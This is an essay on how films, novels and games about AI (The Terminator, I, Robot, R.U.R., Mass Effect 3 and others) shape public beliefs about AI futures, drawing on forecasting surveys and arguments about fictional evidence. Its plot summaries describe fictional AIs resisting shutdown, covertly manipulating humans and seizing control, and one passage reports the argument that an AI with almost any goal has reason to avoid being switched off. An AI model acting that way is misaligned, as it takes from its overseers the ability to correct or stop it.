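# How Fictional AI Endings Shape Which AI Futures People Think Possible

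## What it means for a story to shape beliefs about the future

In 2021 a university student in Budapest told an interviewer, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report the remark in *Envisioning AI futures*, which draws on their interviews with students about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. *The Terminator* (1984) is a film about a military computer network that starts a nuclear war and then builds machines to hunt down the survivors. The many films, novels and games about AI tend to end in one of a few ways. Often the machines turn on their makers. In other stories they kill a great many people for what they take to be the good of the rest, or humans and machines become one kind of being. Researchers disagree about whether such endings change which AI futures are taken seriously by filmgoers, the scientists who build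 AI or the officials who regulate it.

The student had not watched the film, so its influence must have reached him some other way. His remark also leaves unclear what "influenced" means. Killer robots may simply have been the first picture that came to mind, or he may have thought a machine revolt could happen, expected one, or wanted laws to prevent it.

### Endings, templates and absorption in a story

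A fictional ending is how a story finally leaves humans and AI, such as in extinction, machine rule, or union. It may differ from the last scene. The heroine of *The Terminator* survives and drives away, but the ending in this sense is the coming war between humans and machines.

A template is a plot outline, with its roles and turning points, that recurs across many stories. In the one most people associate with *The Terminator*, people build a machine to protect them, the machine becomes self-aware and decides that people are the threat, and a few survivors fight back. People can learn a template from jokes, stock photographs and conversation without having seen any of the stories that use it, which is presumably what happened to the student. Knowing a template also does not commit anyone to a particular ending, since the same outline can end with human extinction or with someone shutting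 the machine down.

Watching or reading the story itself involves a different process, which psychologists call narrative transportation. It is a state of absorption in which attention, feeling and mental imagery all focus on the events of the story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, took the image from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses sight of parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. They proposed three reasons why transportation might change beliefs: absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with what they read, the events feel more like personal experience, and readers grow attached to the characters, whose experiences and opinions then carry more weight.

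Gerrig also suggested that when a story ends unhappily, absorbed readers start working out what could have gone differently. If he is right, a grim ending can do more than make people expect a grim future. A film in which the machines win may also lead some viewers to think about how to prevent that outcome.

Psychologists have since qualified the idea that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. In their review, *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) describe attention as rising and falling over the course of a story, and they cite one study in which people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. They define a narrative as a connected series of events with characters, the passage of time, and cause and effect. A list of arguments about AI risk does not meet that definition, even if it is frightening.

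Transportation requires exposure to a story, so an experimenter can produce it in one group and withhold it from another, but can't withhold a template that both groups already know. Suppose an experimenter shows a robot-uprising film to half the participants and finds that their views barely differ from those of the other half. The film may have had no effect, or the template may have shaped everyone's views years earlier, which the comparison would miss.

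### Imagination, possibility, expectation and preference

Stories might change four different things, and writers on AI and fiction often run them together.

A person can *imagine* a future if they can picture it in some detail, however unlikely it is. They think it *possible* if they believe it could happen, given how the world works, and they *expect* it if they think it likely. Their *preference* is what they want done, such as a ban, a subsidy, a treaty, or nothing at all. Vicsek and Pinter distinguish imagination from expectation and asked their interviewees about each separately.

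The distinction between thinking an outcome possible and expecting it is just as useful. In mid-2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 2 percent chance that AI would, by 2100, directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This estimate assumed that AI progresses slowly until 2030. An expert who gives that answer thinks the catastrophe is possible but unlikely. People who agree on the estimate can still disagree about what to do. One person may find a 2 percent risk intolerable and want strict controls, while another may accept it in exchange for better medicine.

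A climate film shows that a story can move the four in different directions. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the Atlantic current that warms Europe fails and a new ice age arrives within days. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed people in a cinema foyer in Norwich, England, immediately before and after the film, using nearly identical questionnaires, and collected 301 complete pairs. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, and 44 percent said afterwards that they would try to do more about it than they already did. Yet their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

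A month later, Lowe and colleagues talked to eleven of the filmgoers in small groups. One said the film had made the effects of climate change more real than a page of statistics could. Most did not believe that events like those in the film could ever happen, and one asked how anybody could freeze the world in a day. So for at least some of this audience, climate change became more vivid and the will to act grew, but the film's events seemed impossible and climate change in general seemed a little further off.

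These shifts are small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation for concern and less for likelihood, and the study had no comparison group that saw a different film. Lowe and colleagues suspected that some of the promises to do more were politeness, and one participant remarked that the feelings fade as daily life goes on. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, which suggests that the film caused general unease about the environment more than it taught people about the climate. But the direction of the shifts matters more here than their size. Concern rose while perceived likelihood fell, so whether a researcher reported that the film made people take climate change more or less seriously would have depended on which of the two they had asked about.

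The same caution applies when a study finds no large change in views. Over 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* reports national telephone surveys conducted that evening, before and after the broadcast. They found no transformation in views of armaments or nuclear war, but they also found a rallying effect that helped President Reagan. This is good evidence against a sudden change in what viewers wanted done, but it leaves open whether they could now picture a nuclear war in a way they couldn't before.

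### Why feasibility is hard to judge for AI

To show that a story misled someone, a critic needs some idea of what that person should have believed. This is fairly easy with *The Day After Tomorrow*, because the world cannot freeze in a day. Critics have far fewer settled facts against which to check stories about AI.

*The feasibility of climate action* (2023) defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions", and climate policy has a good deal of history to base those assumptions on. Countries have replaced one source of energy with another before, some quickly and some slowly. A research project featured in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* uses those past and ongoing transitions as evidence of what is achievable. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for machines that can outdo people at most kinds of work, because no society has yet lived with such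 machines.

Experts disagree widely about what AI will be able to do. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of several hundred AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. One of its early questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave broadly similar answers as groups, so asking a different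 profession would not have helped much.

Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and a co-author of the study, explains the difficulty in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since the prizes began in 2000, and he estimated that the problems were about a century old on average. That history suggested slow progress, but AI was improving rapidly on mathematics tests. When the interviewer asked whether those tests were a fair comparison, Mayland said he did not know. He settled on 40 percent by 2030, compared with the median expert's 20.4 percent.

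Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It would be a little unfair to mark the experts down for this, because their question required official recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Some of the low estimates may reflect that rule rather than doubts about AI. Still, the result came within about a year of the forecast, in which the experts' estimates covered most of the scale.

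There is even less to check forecasts against on larger questions. By spring 2026 the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outdoes most skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work) was 2050, assuming it comes this century. The middle half of the probability runs from 2039 to 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about any such figure: experts have no track record of predicting this event, so nobody can tell how far to trust their percentages, and their answers shift substantially with the framing of the question. The second International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, calls the overall trajectory of AI "deeply uncertain", as quoted in Computer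 Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It leaves open a slowdown or plateau before 2030, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026).

Experts also change their minds quickly. Among those who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent, presumably not because of a film. Any comparison of public opinion before and after a popular film about AI therefore has to account for changes that news during the same period may have caused.

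Some fictional endings are still better forecasts than others. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel puts the chance of the catastrophe described above at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100. A viewer who leaves the cinema certain that AI will kill much of humanity by 2030 is therefore far from the panel's estimate. But a viewer whose estimate for 2100 rises from 2 percent to 10 percent has moved from the panel's figure for slow progress to its figure for rapid progress. Whether the film has misled that viewer depends on whether it supplied a reason to expect rapid progress or only a memorable picture of disaster.

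### Four views of what fiction does

The literature contains four competing views. The first is that fiction misleads people by giving them hopes and fears about AI that the technology does not justify and that are hard to correct later. The second is that fiction helps people reason by presenting futures they would not otherwise have considered and giving them something definite to argue about. The third is that the dominant stories distract from other matters, especially the harms of AI systems already in use. The fourth is that fiction has little effect because audiences know it is fiction and discount it.

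The first two are easier to combine than they look. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, accepts both. The same film could well mislead one viewer and prompt another to think.

The sceptical view concerns only what people expect to happen. Vicsek and Pinter trace it to the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who found that most people in her British research on biotechnology did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen. Her finding does not show which futures those people could picture, or which ones never occurred to them.

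The view about attention concerns something separate from the four things distinguished above. After watching a film, a person might think a machine uprising is as likely as before and want the same laws, yet talk more about killer robots than about the software that screens job applications. The view could therefore be correct even if no film had ever changed anyone's estimate of how likely an outcome is.

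## The endings that recur: rebellion, benevolent culling and merger

Writers who think fiction misleads people about AI, or distracts them, usually have the same few films in mind. In most of those films, AI rebels against its makers, kills many people for the supposed good of the rest (benevolent culling), or merges with humans. Several of the films end differently from how people tend to remember them.

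### Rebellion

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers rebel against humans. An island factory makes the robots out of synthetic flesh and sells them all over the world. Helena, who belongs to a league that wants to free them, visits the factory and marries its general manager. Ten years later, robots do most of the world's work, people have almost stopped having children, and one of the factory's scientists has been making robots more like humans. The robots revolt, besiege the factory and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But Helena has burned the only formula for making robots, so the robots are dying out too. In the last act, two robots fall in love, each offers to die for the other, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

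Čapek thought this ending was hopeful, with humanity surviving in another form, and he was disappointed that critics took the play as pessimistic. The English adaptation may have contributed to that reading, since it cut the last act heavily and dropped most of Alquist's closing speech. The robots' motive was also more political than later imitations suggest. Higbie, in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, calls the play a story of workers' revolution, which appealed both to people who hoped for a revolt and to people who feared one.

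*The Terminator* has almost none of this background. A soldier from 2029 explains in a few sentences that a network of defence computers "got smart", saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". The 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, gives a different cause. The operators of the network, Skynet, panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to films about AI, combines the two versions, which is probably how most people remember them.

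In the first Terminator film Skynet concludes that people must die, while in the second it is defending itself. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that many people in the field dislike the comparison with Skynet because popular culture treats it as malicious. Others reply that Skynet wouldn't need to hate people to resist being switched off, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on so that it can pursue that goal.

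When *The Matrix* (1999) begins, the machines have won. Morpheus, a human rebel leader, explains that people in the early twenty-first century created AI, "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines", and that a war followed. He does not know who struck first. Humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines began to farm humans for energy while keeping their minds in a simulation of ordinary life. The film ends with its hero, Neo, promising to show the other prisoners the truth. In the final film of the trilogy, *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), he makes a deal with the machines instead. He stops a rogue program that threatens both sides, and they call off their attack on the last human city and let anyone who wants to leave the simulation go. The trilogy ends in a truce, but the first film's image of humans in pods is better known.

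None of these works gives much reason for the machines to all be on the same side, though the characters in *R.U.R.* notice the problem. During the siege, they wonder whether they should have made separate national robots that could not understand one another. Not every rebellion concerns the whole world. AISafety.info points out that the AIs in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Ex Machina* (2014) have narrower or less certain aims. HAL kills most of the crew of one spaceship, and Ava wants to get out of the house where her maker keeps her.

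### Benevolent culling

The 2004 film *I, Robot* is set in Chicago in 2035, where household robots obey three laws from Isaac Asimov's stories: a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. VIKI, the central computer of the company that makes the robots, sees that people still fight wars and poison the planet despite this protection. It concludes that protecting humanity means sacrificing some humans and taking freedom from the rest. The newest robots then order everyone indoors and attack those who resist. A detective and a robot psychologist, together with Sonny, a robot who can disregard the laws, destroy VIKI, and the other robots go into storage. The last shot shows Sonny on a hill, with the stored robots looking up at him.

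In *I, Robot*, VIKI imposes a curfew and kills those who resist. It does not want to destroy humanity, and most people would have survived its plan, so even "culling" is a slightly strong word for it. Yet people often remember the film as a plain rebellion. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* lists it with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as variations on one scenario, in which a master race of robots sets out to destroy humanity.

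Asimov's treatment of the idea was much quieter than the film's, which kept the reasoning but added an army of robots. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in the book that gave the film its name, four great computers run the world's economy and begin to make small errors. The errors are deliberate and remove certain opponents of the machines from their positions, but do them no worse harm. The psychologist Susan Calvin is rather pleased to conclude that the machines now steer humanity for its own good and that nobody can stop them.

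In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark uses an alien intelligence to complete Ultron, a program meant to keep the peace on Earth. Within minutes of waking, Ultron decides that humanity is the obstacle to peace. He builds an army of bodies, lifts a city into the sky and plans to drop it like an asteroid. At times he wants to force humans to evolve, as earlier extinctions forced other species to, and at other times he expects only metal to survive. The heroes evacuate the city and blow it up, and Vision, an android with a kinder view of people, destroys Ultron's last body.

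*I Am Mother* (2019) begins after human extinction. In a sealed bunker, a robot called Mother raises a girl from an embryo and teaches her ethics. After a wounded woman arrives from outside, the girl learns that Mother destroyed an earlier child who fell short of its standard. She also learns that Mother is a single mind controlling all the machines outside, and that it caused the extinction because it thought humanity was slowly destroying itself and wanted to raise better people. At the end, Mother lets the girl shoot its body and leaves her to bring up her newborn brother and thousands of embryos. Mother had been preparing her for this role, so it is the only one of the three AIs whose plan succeeds.

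All three films accept part of the AI's case. The heroes reject its remedy, but nobody disproves VIKI's or Mother's forecast that humanity will ruin itself. Sonny tells VIKI that he can see the logic of its plan but that it seems "too heartless". The films don't consider whether one machine could know the future of a whole species.

### Merger

The Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) follows Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer with an almost entirely artificial body, as she hunts a hacker called the Puppet Master. The hacker turns out to be a government ministry's espionage program that has become self-aware. It asks for political asylum. It can copy itself, but it doesn't consider itself fully alive because it can't die or have offspring that differ from it. It proposes merging with Kusanagi, and they merge while government snipers fire on them. The new being wakes in a child's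 body, says that it is no longer either of the two, and looks out over the city and the network it can now enter.

*Transcendence* (2014) has a similar union and ends by destroying it. Anti-technology activists fatally poison Will Caster, an AI researcher, and his wife Evelyn uploads his mind to a computer. He then builds a laboratory in the desert, where microscopic machines heal the sick and link them to his mind. The government and the activists join forces against him. Evelyn begins to doubt that he is still her husband and agrees to carry a virus into his system. Will takes it in, which kills them both and shuts down computers and electricity around the world. In the final scene, drops of water in the couple's old garden still contain working machines.

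In some games the player chooses the ending. At the end of *Deus Ex* (2000), the hero can merge with an AI called Helios and govern the world, hand power back to an old secret society, or destroy the global communications network and begin a new dark age. The backstory of the 2003 sequel combines parts of all three endings.

*Mass Effect 3* (2012) combines all three templates in one plot. Every 50,000 years, enormous machines called Reapers harvest the galaxy's advanced civilisations. The AI that directs them, the Catalyst, says this is a kindness, because "the created will always rebel against their creators" and would otherwise wipe out organic life for good. The player can destroy all artificial life, take control of the Reapers, or fuse organic and artificial life. All three options rest on the Catalyst's premise, which players have good reason to doubt if they earlier made peace between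 a species and the machines that had rebelled against it. After fierce complaints about the endings, the developer, BioWare, released a longer version in which the player can also refuse to choose, in which case the Reapers win.

### What the plots take for granted

| | Rebellion | Benevolent culling | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | One network, or many machines acting together | One mind running many bodies | One mind that joins with a person or absorbs people |
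| Its motives | Fear, resentment, a wish for freedom | Concern for humanity, often parental | Love, curiosity, a wish for offspring |
| The turning point | The machine wakes, or the revolt breaks out | The AI reinterprets its purpose | A mind is joined or uploaded |
| The final state | Extinction, machine rule or human victory | A remade humanity, or a destroyed AI | A new kind of being, or a costly refusal |

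All three templates assume that one AI, or one bloc of machines, matters far more than any other, and that a single moment decides the outcome. They also give the AI motives that a person could have, although Skynet's defenders can explain its behaviour in less emotional terms. They are less consistent in assuming a clear final state, since *I, Robot* and *Transcendence* both close on a hint that things aren't over. Even so, the question left open is nearly always who will be in charge. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

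Letting players choose an ending changes little. *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3* let the player choose who rules, but in both games one person still decides everyone's future.

### Rarer and missing endings

Some well-known works end differently. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, uses nuclear missiles to force obedience and promises an end to war and famine under its rule. This is a harsh form of guardianship. The computer has several scientists killed, but humanity survives, and the film ends with the machine in charge and its designer still defiant. In *Her* (2013), the AI companions outgrow their users and leave for somewhere people can't follow. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* mentions a related case in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, in which a military supercomputer stops helping humans win wars because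 it finds war illogical.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, depict lasting coexistence between humans and AIs. Vastly superior AIs called Minds run a rich interstellar society, and its human members mostly enjoy themselves. The Royal Society calls the series the most sustained fictional treatment of government by benevolent AI. The plots tend to come from the Culture's dealings with outsiders, since life inside it has few crises.

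Fiction seldom ends with people gradually losing influence while nothing in particular goes wrong. "The Evitable Conflict" does, but *WALL-E* (2008) is more typical. Its passengers have handed their thinking to computers over many generations, but then the captain stands up and fights the autopilot for control of the ship. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) begins with a similar dependence and ends with the machine's collapse.

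Endings with many competing AIs are also scarce. When a story starts with two AIs, they often merge, as the American and Soviet computers do in *Colossus* and the two AIs do in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). Helios in *Deus Ex* was also formed from two earlier programs. Even fewer stories end in a long stalemate between humans and machines. The truce in *The Matrix Revolutions* is perhaps the closest example in a famous film. AISafety.info suggests that such gaps exist because some dangerous scenarios would make dull entertainment.

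### What the counts of AI fiction found

Famous examples, like those above, are poor evidence of how common an ending is. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) calls rebellion the most potent of our fears about AI and traces it from *R.U.R.* to *Ex Machina*, but it is a short history that covers the obvious films. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) likewise discusses *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*. These films may have been more influential than the rest, but they are not necessarily typical.

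Cave and Dihal also surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- *Immortality and inhumanity.* AI might let people live much longer, but they might lose their identity in the process.
- *Ease and obsolescence.* It might free people from work, or leave them with no purpose.
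- *Gratification and alienation.* It might satisfy people's desires so well that they no longer need one another.
- *Dominance and uprising.* It might give its owners power over others, or turn on them.

In each pair, control determines whether the hope gives way to the fear. Rebellion fits the last pair exactly. Merger fits the first fairly well, since Evelyn Caster uploads her husband to save his life and then wonders who he is. Benevolent culling has no pair of its own. VIKI's turn against people counts as an uprising, but its motive is to keep them safe. Because the survey mixes fiction with non-fiction and classifies hopes and fears rather than endings, it can't be used to work out what share of stories end in any of the three ways.

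Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, sorted 115 fictional AIs into four groups. Working with seven Japanese science fiction experts, six critics and one writer, they chose the AIs, mostly from novels, for variety, social impact and originality. Two experts scored each AI on traits such as consciousness, command of language and human shape, using a five-point scale from 0 to 1. A statistical procedure then grouped AIs with similar scores, producing 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 25 systems that serve as infrastructure and 18 simpler machines.

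These groups cut across the templates. Čapek's robots count as human-like, HAL as a buddy and Skynet as infrastructure, though all three kill the people they were built to serve. One of the traits was friendliness to humans, and the group averages for it lie between 0.56 and 0.84. Even the infrastructure group, which includes Skynet, averages 0.82. These figures suggest that, at least to Japanese experts, rebellion looks more dominant in a list of famous films than in a wider reading of the genre. They don't prove that most fictional AI is friendly, because the experts chose the list for its variety.

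A study of films alone gives confrontation more weight. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, found 113 films about robots and AI in the Internet Movie Database. They ran 565 pages of plot synopses through software that groups passages with similar vocabulary. The largest of the six groups, which they named "antagonist", made up 27 percent of the text the software could classify. *The Terminator* and its sequels dominate it. The second largest, "support", made up 22 percent. In this group, which is mostly *Star Wars*, AI helps humans fight.

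Those percentages measure text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The words that mark the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "truck" and "pistol", which suggests that the software was partly detecting action scenes. It separated *The Terminator* from *The Matrix*, which it grouped with stories about systems that dictate people's behaviour, and from *Colossus*, which it grouped with stories about governments and armies. Peiro and colleagues also cite earlier research on cyborg films, which found that the robot must become more human to get a happy ending. *R.U.R.*, now a century old, fits that finding, since its two surviving robots earn their future by falling in love.

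So none of the three counts supports a claim like "most AI stories end in rebellion". To test that claim, someone would have to record how each story in a representative sample ends.

### Differences between countries

The counts don't show whether Japanese stories treat robots as friends and Western stories treat them as threats, as is commonly claimed. Osawa and colleagues could have compared their 55 Japanese AIs with their 52 American ones but did not, and they warn that their Japanese experts may have given the results a Japanese slant. The workshops behind the Royal Society report dealt with the English-speaking West.

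Some individual works are suggestive. Hollywood's 2017 remake of *Ghost in the Shell* dropped the merger with an AI. Its heroine is instead invited to join minds with a man who has an artificial body, and she declines because she belongs where she is. The Indian film *Enthiran* (2010), however, is a fairly familiar rebellion story in which a robot falls in love with his maker's fiancée and later builds an army of copies of himself. For China, Nummi's master's thesis, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (2022), examines two short stories, far too few to characterise a country's fiction.

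American films are also watched more widely abroad than other countries' films. Peiro and colleagues cite industry figures showing that American productions hold 69 percent of the European market, and the student in Budapest named an American film. A country's own stories may therefore be a poor guide to the endings its people know.

### Films of 2025 and 2026

Recent films still use the old templates. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity seizes one country's nuclear arsenal after another, until the heroes trap it in a storage device. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) opens with a man from a ruined future who bursts into a Los Angeles diner to recruit its customers against a rogue AI. Alex Proyas, who directed *I, Robot*, has been making a musical film of *R.U.R.*

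Other films change who causes the harm. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a weapons company brings two soldier programs into the physical world. Ares disobeys his owner, protects the woman he was sent to capture and ends the film free and at peace with humans, while Athena, who follows her orders exactly, does most of the damage. The murderous doll of *M3GAN* (2022) returns in *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) to defend people from a military android. *Terminator 2* had already set a good machine against a bad one in 1991, with a reprogrammed killer. *Mercy* (2026) moves further from the templates. A detective has 90 minutes to persuade an AI judge that he did not murder his wife. The judge eventually helps him, and humanity's survival is never in question.

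## The view that fiction misleads people about AI

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large threats. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she complains that when the institute began to talk publicly about the risks of AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She says that when people try to imagine a powerful AI, they tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although she thinks real systems have no malice.

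The complaint that fiction misleads people about AI is common among those who worry about AI, and its two best-known proponents are very worried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), put the chance that a disaster of any kind will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects at 25 percent or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the first to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Both think films are a bad basis for any opinion about the future, whether fearful or calm.

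Yudkowsky calls the mistake of drawing conclusions about the world from invented events "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence". He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk and then wrote an essay about it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) later tied the idea to experiments on how people estimate probabilities.

### Vivid plots and their probability

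A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread belief over several outcomes, but an author has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero creeps aboard an alien spacecraft, carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. Nobody would read a whole novel written this way, so the author settles every detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings. People then refer to all these details together by a short name such as "the Matrix scenario", which hides how many separate guesses the scenario contains.

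A film's plot can be unlikely even when each step in it is likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the plot needs five things to happen, and that each has a 70 percent chance if the ones before it have happened. The chance that all five happen is about 17 percent.

| What has to happen | Chance that the plot has held up so far |
|---|---|
| A government builds an AI that can run its defences | 70% |
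| It gives the AI control of its weapons | 49% |
| The AI comes to see people as a threat | 34% |
| The AI attacks before anyone can switch it off | 24% |
| Survivors organise and defeat it | 17% |

Every step is more likely than not, yet the whole plot has only about a one in six chance. The statement that an AI will attack people must be at least as likely, because it covers this plot and every other one in which an AI attacks. But by the fifth step viewers have causes, motives and characters, so they may well find the story more convincing than the statement.

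Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to 88 students as a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and had cared deeply about discrimination. Yudkowsky reports that 89 percent of the students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

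Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some attendees to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events.

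Added detail can also change how much people will pay. In another experiment that Yudkowsky cites, business students were about to travel to Bangkok. One group offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while another offered $7.44 for insurance on the complete trip, which includes that flight. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

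The forecasters' error may be more forgivable than it looks. Each of them saw only one version, so those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. It is reasonable to raise an estimate after learning of a new route. A film can also show viewers a route they had overlooked, which is part of the case for fiction as a thought experiment.

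Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead in the other direction, by making an outcome look too unlikely, as Yudkowsky himself has warned. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. That put Trump's overall chance below 2 percent, but he won. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his estimated chance at the fifth should go up. A sceptic who forgets this can make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

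The 17 percent above also applies to only one plot. The chance that AI causes a disaster by some route could be much higher, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up a long list of guesses that are each slightly too high will produce a very large number.

### Good-story bias

Studios and novelists don't choose plots by how likely they are to happen. The science fiction critic Gary Westfahl (2009) says that writers in the genre keep having to explain this. They explore possible futures to entertain readers or give them something to think about.

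Bostrom argued that if television, films and novels shape our intuitions about which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the chance of futures that make good stories, because they seem more familiar. He called this good-story bias. His example was a film that nobody makes, in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes its place. He wrote that "it wouldn't be much fun to watch", but thought this scenario might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off monsters or robot warriors.

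Some famous stories do end in extinction, and Bostrom's bibliography lists two about nuclear war, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and the novel *On the Beach*. In both, though, the characters see it coming for most of the story. In *I Am Mother*, the extinction has already happened when the film begins.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a viewer should make of all the rebellion films. These numbers are invented too. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds much like ours, and suppose that AI will one day rebel in 100 of them. A viewer who doesn't know which of these worlds is the real one should start at 10 percent. Now suppose that studios choose plots purely for drama. A rebellion is just as dramatic whether or not one is coming, so studios turn out plenty of rebellion films in, say, 90 percent of the worlds of each kind. That makes 90 worlds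 with a rebellion and 810 without. A viewer who notices plenty of rebellion films must be in one of these 900 worlds, and AI rebels in 90 of them, so the probability is still 10 percent:

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1

Any other figure would give the same answer as 90 percent, as long as it is the same for both kinds of world.

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who uses the name skluug argues that stories about rogue AI are popular because their premise is plausible: people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. If so, studios would make fewer such films in a world where the premise was silly. Suppose AI rebels in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and studios make many of these films in 90 of those 100 worlds but in only 540, or 60 percent, of the other 900. A viewer who sees many such films is then in one of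 630 worlds, and AI rebels in 90 of them, so the probability of a rebellion rises from 10 to about 14 percent.

Even that is probably generous. Stories about vampires and alien invasions have also long been popular, so a plot evidently doesn't need a plausible premise to sell. *The Terminator* wasn't based on inside knowledge of AI, either. A viewer who has already heard skluug's two-part premise learns very little from seeing that some screenwriters thought of it too. A hundred films that copy one template are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

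Bostrom suggests that people who think good-story bias is real may want to raise their confidence in boring hypotheses and lower it in dramatic ones. This correction makes sense for people whose intuitions films have distorted, but anyone films never influenced would overcorrect by following it. He offers no way to tell how large the correction should be. He also describes the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. One study found that the public overestimates many common health risks, and another found the public's estimates consistent with rational judgment.

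### Starting a discussion from a film

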